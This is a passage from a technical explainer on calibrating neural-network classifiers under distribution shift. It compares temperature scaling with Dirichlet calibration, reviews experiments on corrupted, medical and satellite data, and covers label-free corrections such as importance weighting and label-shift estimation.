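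Temperature scaling can leave errors of this kind even when the class frequencies haven't changed. Alexandari and colleagues compared the average predicted probability of each CIFAR-10 class with its actual frequency, using data from the same distribution as the validation set. The two differed significantly more after temperature scaling than after bias-corrected temperature scaling, their version with an added intercept for each class. But *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) points out that intercepts alone can correct for label shift but not for other miscalibration in the network.

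### Which class frequencies does a correction assume?

A Dirichlet map fitted on source data builds the source class frequencies into every corrected probability through its intercept. Temperature scaling has no intercept, but its results usually still reflect the class frequencies of the network's training data, because the network has learned them and temperature scaling doesn't replace them.

The two methods can therefore assume different frequencies. Suppose the network in the table above was trained where half of the patients had the condition, and the developer fitted the correction at a clinic where 10% had it. The fitted temperature is 1, and Dirichlet calibration, with enough labels and little regularisation, changes 0.8 to 0.31. The developer then uses both corrections in three hospitals:

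| Frequency of the condition | Correct probability | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Dirichlet calibration gives the right probabilities in the hospital that resembles the clinic, and temperature scaling does so in the hospital that resembles the training data. Both are wrong in the third hospital, though Dirichlet calibration is closer. The ODIR penalty shrinks the intercept towards 0, so a strongly penalised Dirichlet map would fall between the two methods.

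If developers know the new class frequencies, they can update the intercept without refitting the matrix. This assumes that the source map was correct and that the inputs within each class stayed the same. The second assumption could fail during a pandemic if doctors start to scan milder cases, because infected lungs would then look different on average.

### Concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

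Suppose 90% of the scans with a reported pneumonia probability of 0.9 used to count as pneumonia. A new guideline excludes a third of those pneumonia cases, so the correct probability is now 0.6. The scans and the network's outputs have not changed, so a developer cannot detect the change from unlabelled scans, however many are available. A developer who knows about the guideline still needs to know which scans it affects.

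Covariate shift changes the inputs, and label shift usually does too. A developer who assumes one of these kinds of shift can sometimes use unlabelled data to adapt the correction, for example by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the new inputs. But concept shift can occur whether or not the mix of inputs changes, so checking the inputs alone can't show that the correction is still valid.

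As the section on labels explained, no method can calibrate every network on unlabelled target data without some assumption about the new labels. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that, for some pair of targets that look the same without labels, any such method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of the two. (They call concept shift "conditional shift".) Suppose the network's answers are all right in one target and right half the time in the other, and the two look the same without labels. A confidence of 0.75 is off by 0.25 in both, and any other confidence is further off in one of them.

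New labels can reveal concept shift. With 100 new labels for scans where the model outputs 0.9, the measured frequency has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 60% would be obvious. The new labels have to follow the new guideline. Where the two guidelines disagree, the old labels are no use for fitting the new correction.

Measuring only overall accuracy can miss the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a large difference proves miscalibration, but a small one does not rule it out. Suppose a language model that grades answers gives half of them a probability of 1 that they are correct and the other half a probability of 0. On one task, all its grades are right. On another, half of the answers in each group are correct. The average probability and the share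 of correct answers are both 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

With enough new labels, a developer can also refit the Dirichlet map after a shift and examine its parameters to study what changed, as Kull and colleagues suggest. Under pure label shift only the intercept should change, so a clear change in the matrix would suggest that something else changed. This works only if the map fits well before and after the shift, and if the change in the matrix is larger than random variation and the penalty could explain.

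### Should the more flexible method transfer worse?

Dirichlet calibration has far more parameters than temperature scaling, so it can fit more patterns in the source data that don't hold in the target data. When source labels are scarce, its larger random error also carries over to the target data. These are reasons to expect it to transfer worse, but not proof that it will.

With unlimited source labels, the best Dirichlet map has a log-loss on the source data at least as low as the best temperature does, because temperature scaling is a special case of Dirichlet calibration. Neither method is guaranteed to do better on the target data. For the 200 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, Dirichlet calibration removed a calibration error of 0.02 in the Brier score, while the best temperature was 1, which changed nothing. If cats were as frequent at each output in new photographs as in the old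 ones, Dirichlet calibration would keep its advantage. But the mix of animals at each output could also change so that the network's original probabilities became correct. Temperature scaling would then have no calibration error, and Dirichlet calibration would introduce one of 0.02.

A more flexible correction helps when only the frequency of each output changes, because it can be close to the ideal map at every output instead of compromising between them. Under label shift, flexibility can help or hurt, as in the example of the three hospitals. When easy and hard inputs get the same output, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration fail in the same way.

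How the methods compare on real data depends on where the network's errors come from. If the network confuses two classes because of what it learned in training, it may well keep confusing them on new inputs, and a correction for that pair would remain useful. If the confusion comes from a few unusual photographs in the validation set, the same correction would do harm. We can't tell by reasoning alone which is more common, so researchers have to fit both methods to the same source labels and score them on labelled target data. They also need to test different kinds of shift separately. A comparison on blurred photographs with unchanged class frequencies, for example, would be little help in predicting how the methods perform when a disease becomes ten times as common.

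## How much calibration is lost on shifted data in experiments?

In experiments, a temperature fitted on source data usually leaves a much larger calibration error on shifted target data than on source data. Compared with no correction, it tends to reduce the target error if the network was overconfident on the source data, but it can increase the error if the network was underconfident there. Almost all the evidence concerns temperature scaling, because researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, tested Dirichlet calibration under shift.

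### Corrupted photographs and scrambled advertising data

In a widely cited experiment, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*) trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and fitted the temperature on clean validation images. They then measured calibration on 80 corrupted copies of each test set, each made by applying one of 16 distortions, such as blur or noise, at one of five strengths. Distorting an image doesn't change its label, so the class frequencies also stay the same.

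They compared seven methods. Besides no correction and temperature scaling, these included an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, and dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of one network switched off. A variant of dropout affects only the last layer. The remaining two methods learn a probability distribution over the weights, either in the whole network or in the last layer. (The whole-network version was too hard to train on ImageNet, so only six methods ran there.)

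The advertising data come from the company Criteo and record whether people clicked on 37 million adverts. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of the categories that describe each advert with random ones, at varying rates.

The table gives quartiles of the ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset. For example, a quarter of the shifted versions had a larger ECE than the 75th percentile.

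| Dataset | Percentile | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25th | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50th | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75th | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 25th | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet | 50th | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | 75th | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | 25th | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
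| Criteo | 50th | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | 75th | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked much less well on corrupted images than on clean ones. Guo and colleagues had used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet to 0.008 on clean CIFAR-10 images. In the experiments on corrupted images, a quarter of the corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 still had an ECE above 0.18 after temperature scaling. The method also reduced ECE by a smaller proportion where ECE was higher. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the median ECE by 61% but the 75th percentile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%.

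Temperature scaling still improved the ECE, the Brier score and the log-loss over the uncorrected networks at all three quartiles on both image datasets. Lehmann and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. That is fair if success means staying well calibrated, but a developer would still have done better to correct these image networks.

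Ensembles did much better on ImageNet, where their ECE at the 75th percentile was less than half that of temperature scaling. They also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images, while temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. Their disadvantage is having to train and run several networks, although five gave most of the benefit of ten. To check whether the extra capacity alone explained the result, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption.

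On Criteo, by contrast, temperature scaling fitted on the original data made the ECE worse than the uncorrected network's at every quartile and raised the median log-loss from 0.788 to 0.829. Ensembles also had a slightly higher median ECE than the uncorrected network, but their log-loss was much lower, at 0.552.

Ovadia and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on handwritten digits and text. When they rotated or moved the digits, temperature scaling had a better Brier score than no correction but a worse one than nearly all the other methods. For text, they trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then gave it posts from ten other topics. All its answers on these posts were wrong, so its confidence should have been much lower. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase its uncertainty on these posts, while the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about them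 than about posts on familiar topics.

### When does an old correction do harm?

Whether a correction does harm depends on the direction of the network's original error. Suppose two networks each get 90% of the source inputs and 70% of the target inputs right, and that the shift doesn't change their logits. There are two classes. The first network has a logit gap of 4 on every prediction, which makes it overconfident on the source data, and the second has a gap of 1.5, which makes it underconfident:

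| | Overconfident network | Underconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before correction | 98.2% | 81.8% |
| Fitted temperature | 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Confidence after correction | 90% | 90% |
| Excess confidence on target data, uncorrected | 28.2 points | 11.8 points |
| Excess confidence on target data, corrected | 20 points | 20 points |

The correction gives both networks the right confidence for the source data, so both are overconfident by 20 points on the target data. This improves the first network's calibration on the target data but worsens the second's, because the second network's original underconfidence had partly made up for the loss of accuracy.

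Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in newer image networks, which are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They fitted corrections on clean images and tested six networks on 95 corrupted copies of ImageNet. For the older networks, the ECE before correction rose with the strength of the corruption. For ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT it fell, because their accuracy dropped more than their confidence, which narrowed the gap between the two.

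Temperature scaling removed this advantage. It improved the newer networks' calibration on clean and mildly corrupted images but could worsen it on strongly corrupted ones. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 0.034 at the fifth.

The same networks were also tested on two sets of unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Temperature scaling improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. It worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It improved the calibration of the ResNet and the older Vision Transformer on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

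Even after a harmful correction, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the corrected older networks under severe shift. They may lose this advantage after fine-tuning. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, the ECE rose with the error rate, as it does for older networks. The researchers attribute the difference to the vast amount of similar data in the original training, not to the architecture.

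In one experiment on satellite images, temperature scaling had almost no effect on the average calibration error on shifted data. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of 16 frozen networks on 400 clean images per dataset, and then added artificial clouds to the test images. At the third of five severities, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose networks.

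Individual networks changed by more than these averages, in both directions. At that severity, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of 6 networks and raised that of 10. The satellite network Prithvi improved most, by 0.066, and the general-purpose network Swin-Tiny got worse by 0.069. They also had the two largest ECEs on clean images, 0.062 and 0.064. Prithvi was probably overconfident on those images and Swin-Tiny underconfident, so the fitted temperatures would have lowered Prithvi's confidence and raised Swin-Tiny's. This explanation fits Swin-Tiny's results at the first severity, where the cloud was lighter and temperature scaling still lowered its ECE by 0.011.

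Even after improving, Prithvi remained badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.52. The average log-loss over the 16 networks fell by about 0.20 at the third severity, but without Prithvi it would have risen slightly.

Underconfidence on the original data could also explain the harm on the Criteo data. In all these cases, a fitted temperature below 1 is a warning sign because it raises the network's confidence, which is risky if accuracy may fall in use.

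### New kinds of object, places and hospitals

Blur, noise and artificial clouds are convenient for experiments, but they may be an easy kind of shift for calibration because the images look wrong. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a less visible shift. They trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" using only some subtypes of each, then tested them on photographs of other subtypes. The correct answer is still "dog", but the training data included no dogs of that kind.

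On 25 categories from ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. The ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. Su and colleagues then corrupted photographs of the familiar subtypes just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered confidence by 18.6 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the new subtypes. They found the same difference on three other datasets, so results on corrupted images may understate the calibration error on new kinds of input.

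The loss was smaller when the training data covered more subtypes. The training data from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, included thousands of species. On new species, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 63.6% and its ECE rose from 0.103 to 0.193.

Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar subtypes reduced the ECE on new ones by 18% to 57%, but it remained higher than on the familiar ones. Confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were wrong on the new subtypes. Changing the temperature can do little to fix this, because it mostly leaves the order of the predictions by confidence unchanged.

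More encouraging results come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. Their paper proposes a training method meant to keep networks calibrated under shift, but it also reports how temperature scaling affects networks trained in the usual way:

| Target data | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling |
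|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 74% | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 48% | 0.412 | 0.133 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 24% | 0.258 | 0.362 |
| Tissue samples from other hospitals | 87% | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Wildlife photographs from other camera sites | 78% | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| Satellite images from other regions and periods | 52% | 0.419 | 0.057 |
| Everyday objects in a new visual style | 34% | 0.365 | 0.151 |

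On the satellite images, the uncorrected network was right about half the time with an average confidence above 90%. Temperature scaling removed 86% of its ECE there, about half on the tissue samples, and about three quarters on the wildlife photographs.

The harm on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fits the explanation above. The network is right on only 24% of the corrupted photographs, so an ECE of 0.362 must come at least partly from overconfidence. The correction almost certainly raised the network's confidence, meaning the fitted temperature was below 1.

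The wildlife result may be partly due to the choice of validation data. Networks trained with several variants of the paper's own method classified 60% to 64% of the validation photographs correctly, but 72% to 77% of the test photographs. Photographs from the cameras used in training should have been easier than the test photographs, so the validation photographs probably came from unfamiliar cameras too. In that case, the temperature fitted to them already allowed for some loss of accuracy. It is also unclear which hospitals supplied the validation tissue samples.

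If so, the result shows that a temperature fitted at one set of new sites can work at other new sites. This helps a developer who can collect labels from a few sites outside the training data, but it is an easier test than fitting the temperature at familiar sites and applying it at new ones. The experiment on objects in a new visual style compares familiar data with new data. The networks were trained on three styles, such as clip art and product photographs, and tested on a fourth. After temperature scaling, the average ECE was 0.031 on the familiar styles and 0.151 on the new one.

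A network that is well calibrated on the source data gains almost nothing from the correction, however badly calibrated it becomes later. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained classifiers of white blood cells on images from one microscope system, using the features of 15 frozen networks. They tested them on three datasets that other laboratories had made with different equipment:

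| Test images and correction | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Same source, uncorrected | 0.004 |
| Other laboratories, uncorrected | 0.35 |
| Other laboratories, temperature fitted on source labels | 0.32 |
| Other laboratories, temperature fitted on target labels | 0.07 |

The temperature fitted on source labels was close to 1, so it barely changed the model's confidence. When fitted on target labels, the same one-parameter method removed about 80% of the calibration error. Most of the error therefore came from using the wrong temperature, and a more flexible map fitted on the same source images would also have lacked the information to correct it. The source ECE of 0.004 may be too low, because images from the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

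Temperature scaling can change confidence in the wrong direction when the test data differ from the data used to fit it. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They fitted temperatures on 202 CheXpert images and tested on more than 1,700 images from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. All four temperatures were between 0.74 and 0.82, so the correction raised the networks' confidence.

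The ECE on the new images hardly changed. It rose from 0.022 to 0.028 in one case and from 0.100 to 0.105 in another, fell from 0.049 to 0.046 in the third and stayed at 0.181 in the fourth. The paper puts more weight on the average confidence of wrong answers, which increased in all four cases, for example from 0.721 to 0.764. But any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every two-class prediction, right or wrong, so that increase alone doesn't show the correction did harm. The Brier score, which covers both right and wrong answers, got slightly worse in three cases and stayed the same in the other.

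The small validation set may have contributed to these low temperatures. A temperature fitted on 202 images is imprecise, and Zhang, Lam and colleagues had already used the same images to choose the best version of each network, which tends to lower the fitted temperature.

There is less evidence on text by new writers. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) covers classifiers that detect signs of conditions such as depression in social media posts. It recommends fitting a new temperature on labelled posts from the new platform, and does so with 625 posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter. Because the temperature was refitted, this test doesn't show whether the old one still works.

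The evidence is even weaker for tabular data. The Criteo experiment is the only tabular one described here, and it creates the shift artificially by randomly replacing categories. That may be a poor model of the shift a bank, for example, would face when using last year's classifier on this year's applicants.

### Is there evidence on Dirichlet calibration?

None of these experiments includes Dirichlet calibration, and direct tests of it on shifted data seem to be missing from the literature or very hard to find. One reason may be that researchers want results they can compare with earlier ones. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) mentions Dirichlet calibration as a more sophisticated alternative but uses temperature scaling, partly because the two most relevant earlier methods for covariate shift had used it.

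Kull and colleagues suggest fitting a new Dirichlet map after a shift. This requires labels for the target data, and it would not show how well a map fitted on source data works on target data.

The closest evidence concerns other flexible corrections. Su and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gave an ECE of 0.253 on new subtypes in a set of 17 animal categories, compared with 0.196 for temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues tested isotonic regression and a method that fits a smooth curve to the confidence. Both did better than temperature scaling on clean ImageNet photographs, but their advantage shrank as the corruption increased. For the older Vision Transformer, temperature scaling was better under the strongest corruption.

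These results give some reason to suspect that flexible corrections lose more calibration under shift, but they don't establish whether this is true of Dirichlet calibration. Isotonic regression and the smooth curve are flexible in a different way, since here they apply one curve to all classes. Vector scaling is closer to Dirichlet calibration, but it has no off-diagonal entries, and its usual form has no penalty like ODIR.

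A comparison under shift that used only ECE could favour temperature scaling even if Dirichlet calibration gave better probabilities overall. In Kull and colleagues' tests on unshifted images, temperature scaling usually had the lower ECE but the higher (worse) Brier score.

The results for temperature scaling also do not show how well Dirichlet calibration works on shifted data. If a network is overconfident on the source data, a Dirichlet map will probably lower its confidence too, which might partly improve calibration on blurred photographs in a similar way. But the map also changes the balance between classes, and blur could make those changes more useful, less useful or harmful.

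A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could fit temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images and compare their Brier scores and classwise ECEs on the 80 corrupted copies.

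## Can a correction be fitted to new data without labels for them?

A correction can be fitted without labels for the new data if the developer makes a correct assumption about how those labels relate to the inputs. Without such an assumption, the same unlabelled data are compatible with very different corrections, as explained in the section on labels. In experiments, label-free methods sometimes improve on a temperature fitted to source data, but fitting with several hundred labels from the new data usually works better.

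### Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target data

Importance weighting reuses the source labels. Under covariate shift only the mix of inputs changes, so a developer can imitate the target data by giving more weight to source examples of the kinds that have become more common. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of source and target inputs that equal x, and let ℓ(x, y) be the log-loss on input x with label y. The average loss on the target data is

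$$\sum_x q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over source data in which each example has the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). It requires P(y | x) to be the same in both datasets, and every kind of input in the target data must also occur in the source data. The developer then chooses the temperature that minimises

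$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\big(x^{(i)}\big)\,\Big[-\ln \text{softmax}\big(z^{(i)}/T\big)_{y_i}\Big]$$

The same weights would work for a Dirichlet map.

Estimating p(x) and q(x) for photographs is very hard, but estimating their ratio is easier. The developer mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains a second classifier, the domain classifier, to predict which dataset each came from. If it gives an input a probability g of coming from the source, Bayes' rule makes the weight (1 − g)/g. The developer already knows where each input came from, so no one has to label the inputs by hand for this task.

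In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, 90% of the source inputs were easy but only 40% of the target inputs were. A good domain classifier gives an easy input a source probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69 and a hard one 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, so the weights are 0.444 and 6. The weighted accuracy on the source data is

$$0.9 \times 0.444 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 6 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

This is the true accuracy on the target data, and it gives the right temperature, 5.31. The network's outputs are the same for easy and hard inputs, so the domain classifier has to use the inputs themselves or features from inside the network.

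Weighting makes the fit less precise because the hard inputs make up a tenth of the source data but now carry 60% of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted sample is about as informative as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted examples, which is about 265 for 1,000 source labels.

Errors in the weights matter too. Suppose the domain classifier is overconfident and doubles its logits, which squares every weight. Or suppose the developer deliberately damps the weights by taking their square roots:

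| Weights | Easy | Hard | Confidence after fitting | What 1,000 source labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90.5% | 1,000 |
| Damped | 0.667 | 2.449 | 82.0% | 714 |
| Correct | 0.444 | 6 | 68.0% | 265 |
| From an overconfident domain classifier | 0.198 | 36 | 52.1% | 110 |

Two 2020 papers, one by Park and colleagues and one by Pampari and Ermon, proposed importance weighting for calibration. Park and colleagues first apply temperature scaling to the domain classifier, which guards against the error in the last row, and then minimise a weighted Brier score. They also train an extra layer that makes source and target features hard to tell apart, to prevent extremely large weights.

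In their tests, weights alone worked well when the two datasets were similar. For a network trained on USPS handwritten digits and tested on MNIST ones, the weights lowered the ECE from 0.37 with ordinary temperature scaling to 0.08. But they raised it from 0.10 to 0.25 when a network trained on MNIST was tested on photographed house numbers. Few handwritten digits resemble house numbers, so the fit depended on a handful of examples whose weights changed greatly from run to run. The extra layer lowered the ECE to 0.09, but the standard deviation over ten runs was still 0.06.

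Weighting also failed on a network trained on office objects taken with a DSLR camera and tested on product pictures from Amazon. Temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.35 to 0.66, and adding weights left it at 0.66. The network got 30% of the Amazon pictures right, so its average confidence must have risen from about 65% to about 96%. The validation set held only 74 photographs, and the network probably got nearly all of them right. Weights can't help in that case, because they can only increase the influence of mistakes the network made on the source data.

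The square roots in the table are a simple version of an idea in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020). Their method raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, and chooses λ and the temperature together to minimize the estimated ECE on the target data. It also reduces random variation in the estimate by using the fact that correct weights average 1. One weakness is that the λ with the lowest estimated ECE may not give the most accurate estimate.

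Three papers have compared the two methods on Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. The networks came from domain adaptation, which trains on unlabelled target images as well as labelled source images. Wang and colleagues found that such training tends to raise both accuracy and ECE. The table gives the average ECE on the target style:

| Comparison | Uncorrected | Temperature, source labels | Weights, Park and colleagues' method | Weights, Wang and colleagues' method | Temperature, target labels |
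|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.268 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.113 | not reported |
| *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.232 | 0.257 | 0.035 |

(The last row averages three training methods and uses bins of equal count.)

The damped weights beat plain temperature scaling in two of the three comparisons. One of those two results is more convincing because it comes from a paper promoting a rival method. In the third comparison, both weighting methods did clearly worse than plain temperature scaling, which ignores the shift. For example, when the source was art and the target was clipart, fitting one network's temperature to the target labels gave 3.61, but Park and colleagues' method gave 0.57, which raised the network's confidence instead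 of lowering it.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* also examines why this happens. It sorts the source images of that pair into five groups by how much they resemble the target. The network was about equally accurate on all five groups but much less accurate on the target images, so no reweighting of the groups could have revealed the loss of accuracy. The thesis concludes that the assumption behind importance weighting is wrong, but the domain classifier may also have detected differences in style that have little to do with difficulty. Domain adaptation makes source and target images harder for the classifier to distinguish, because it trains the network to give them similar features. If the features became identical, every weight would be 1 and weighting would change nothing, however inaccurate the network was on the target.

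A developer can check some of this without target labels. If the domain classifier separates the two datasets almost perfectly, they barely overlap, and the rule of thumb above will show that only a few source labels count. The weighted source data should also match the target data in anything measurable, such as average brightness or average confidence. But checking whether similar inputs still have the same class probabilities requires target labels.

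### Estimating the new class frequencies

Under label shift, the inputs within each class stay the same, so the developer only needs to learn the k new class frequencies. The network's predictions on unlabelled target data are enough to estimate them. In an earlier example, a network reported a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 that a patient had a condition. On source data where half of the patients had it, the network reported 0.8 for 80% of those with the condition and 20% of those without. These rates carry over to the target data. If the network now reports 0.8 for 26% of patients, the new frequency π′ must satisfy

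$$0.8\,\pi' + 0.2\,(1 - \pi') = 0.26 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \pi' = 0.1$$

With k classes there is one such equation for each predicted class:

$$\text{share predicted as } i \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(\text{predicted as } i \mid \text{class } j)\;\pi'_j$$

The developer measures the shares on the target data and the probabilities on the source data, then solves for the frequencies. The estimates are less precise when the network is worse at telling the classes apart. With 1,000 target patients, the share of 26% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Solving for π′ divides that error by 0.8 − 0.2, which increases it to 2.3 points. Errors in the source probabilities add to that.

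Alexandari and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood instead, which uses the full probabilities. One way to compute it is to start from the source frequencies, adjust every target probability by Bayes' rule, take the averages as the new frequencies, and repeat. In the example, the estimate falls from 50% to 35.6%, 26.9% and 21.7%, and eventually settles at 10%. The developer then changes the intercepts as described in the section on shift, which turns a reported 0.8 into 0.31. Alternatively, the developer can refit the map on the source labels, weighting each example by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one.

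Maximum likelihood needs calibrated source probabilities. If a network gives dogs an average probability of 12% when only 10% of the source photographs show dogs, the procedure will estimate a higher share of dogs in the target data even if nothing has changed. Dirichlet calibration should work better than temperature scaling here, because its intercepts can remove this kind of error.

Pampari and Ermon tested a case in which the class frequencies are known exactly. They built two-class problems from CIFAR-10 and changed only the ratio of the classes. They describe this as covariate shift, but it is in effect label shift. When the ratio went from 1:4 to 4:1, a temperature fitted to the source labels gave an ECE of 0.124. Weighting the two classes by 4 and 0.25 lowered the ECE to 0.030, close to the 0.027 achieved with target labels. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the ratio.

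Unlabelled data can sometimes disprove label shift. In the medical example, under label shift the network would report 0.8 for between 20% and 80% of patients, however common the condition is. A share of 10% would imply a frequency of −17%, so something else must have changed. A network with many possible outputs allows a stricter test, because the distribution of target outputs must be a mixture of the output distributions for the source classes. Passing the test doesn't prove label shift, since a change in the mix of inputs can produce the same outputs.

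### Fitting on distorted validation data

A developer who expects blurred or noisy inputs can blur or add noise to copies of the validation photographs and fit the correction on them as usual, since the copies keep their labels. This assumes that the network's confidence and accuracy change on the distorted copies much as they will on the real target data.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* tests two versions. Both use the clean validation images and copies pixelated at five strengths. The first fits one temperature to all six sets together and needs no target data. The second fits a temperature to each set, computes the network's average confidence on unlabelled target images, and uses the temperature from the set where the average confidence was closest. A hundred target images were enough for this. The ECEs were:

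| Target data | Uncorrected | Clean images | All six sets | Closest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white drawings | 0.223 | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.107 |
| Office-Home, average over 12 pairs of styles | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| VisDA, real photographs after rendered ones, average over 6 networks | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.141 | 0.172 |

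Both versions also did better than importance weighting on images with other distortions, such as blur and noise. On ImageNet-Sketch, the two weighting methods raised the ECE to 0.39 and 0.52. But the benefit of distortion varied. On VisDA, the ECE after fitting to all six sets ranged from 0.05 to 0.22, depending on how the network was trained.

Choosing the closest set works only if a given fall in confidence comes with the same fall in accuracy on pixelated images as on the target data. In the example of easy and hard inputs, confidence didn't fall at all, so the method would choose the clean images and keep the old temperature. Su and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which new subtypes of familiar objects lowered a network's confidence less than distortions that reduced its accuracy by the same amount. The method would then choose too mild a distortion and leave the network overconfident.

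Distorted images can also help estimate the network's accuracy on the target data. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) introduced this approach, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* describes it in more detail. The procedure is:

1. Make 50 altered copies of the labelled source validation set, by cropping or blurring for example, and measure the network's accuracy on each.
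2. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from how far a copy lies from the original set, and use it to predict the accuracy on the target data.
3. Divide the source examples into bins by confidence, and multiply each bin's accuracy by the ratio of the predicted target accuracy to the source accuracy.
4. Choose the temperature that brings the confidences on the target data closest to these accuracies.

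On Office-Home, this gave an average ECE of 0.087, compared with 0.153 for a temperature fitted to source labels and 0.035 for one fitted to target labels. The predicted accuracy was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, roughly the error expected when estimating accuracy from 130 labelled target images. The third step assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion at every level of confidence. The thesis supports this with a plot for one pair of styles.

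A developer can test any of these procedures by leaving out one kind of distortion, such as blur, and checking the correction on it with the source labels. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* did this and found that the choice of distortion made little difference. This test covers only artificial changes. A developer would need labels from a new hospital to find out whether its scans behave like pixelated ones.

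### Letting the temperature depend on the input

Another option is to give each input its own temperature. In the example of easy and hard inputs, a temperature of 1.36 would give the easy ones a confidence of 95%, and a very high temperature would give the hard ones 50%. These temperatures stay correct for any mix of easy and hard inputs. On the target data, they would give a log-loss of 0.495, compared with 0.627 for the best single temperature.

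Zhang and colleagues describe several methods that train a small model to choose a temperature for each input, using distorted validation images or labelled data from other sources. The model might learn that grainy images need a higher temperature. *DA-Cal* (2026), which studies networks that label every pixel of an image, likewise calls a single temperature for all images unrealistic when the source and target data differ.

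These methods assume that the signs of a difficult input stay the same in the new data. If graininess was the only sign in the distorted images, the model will not identify a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal as difficult. The developer can compare the features of the target inputs with those of the training inputs, and distrust the temperature where they differ greatly. Even if the features are similar, the developer needs labels to confirm that the temperature is right.

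### Training a network that needs less correction

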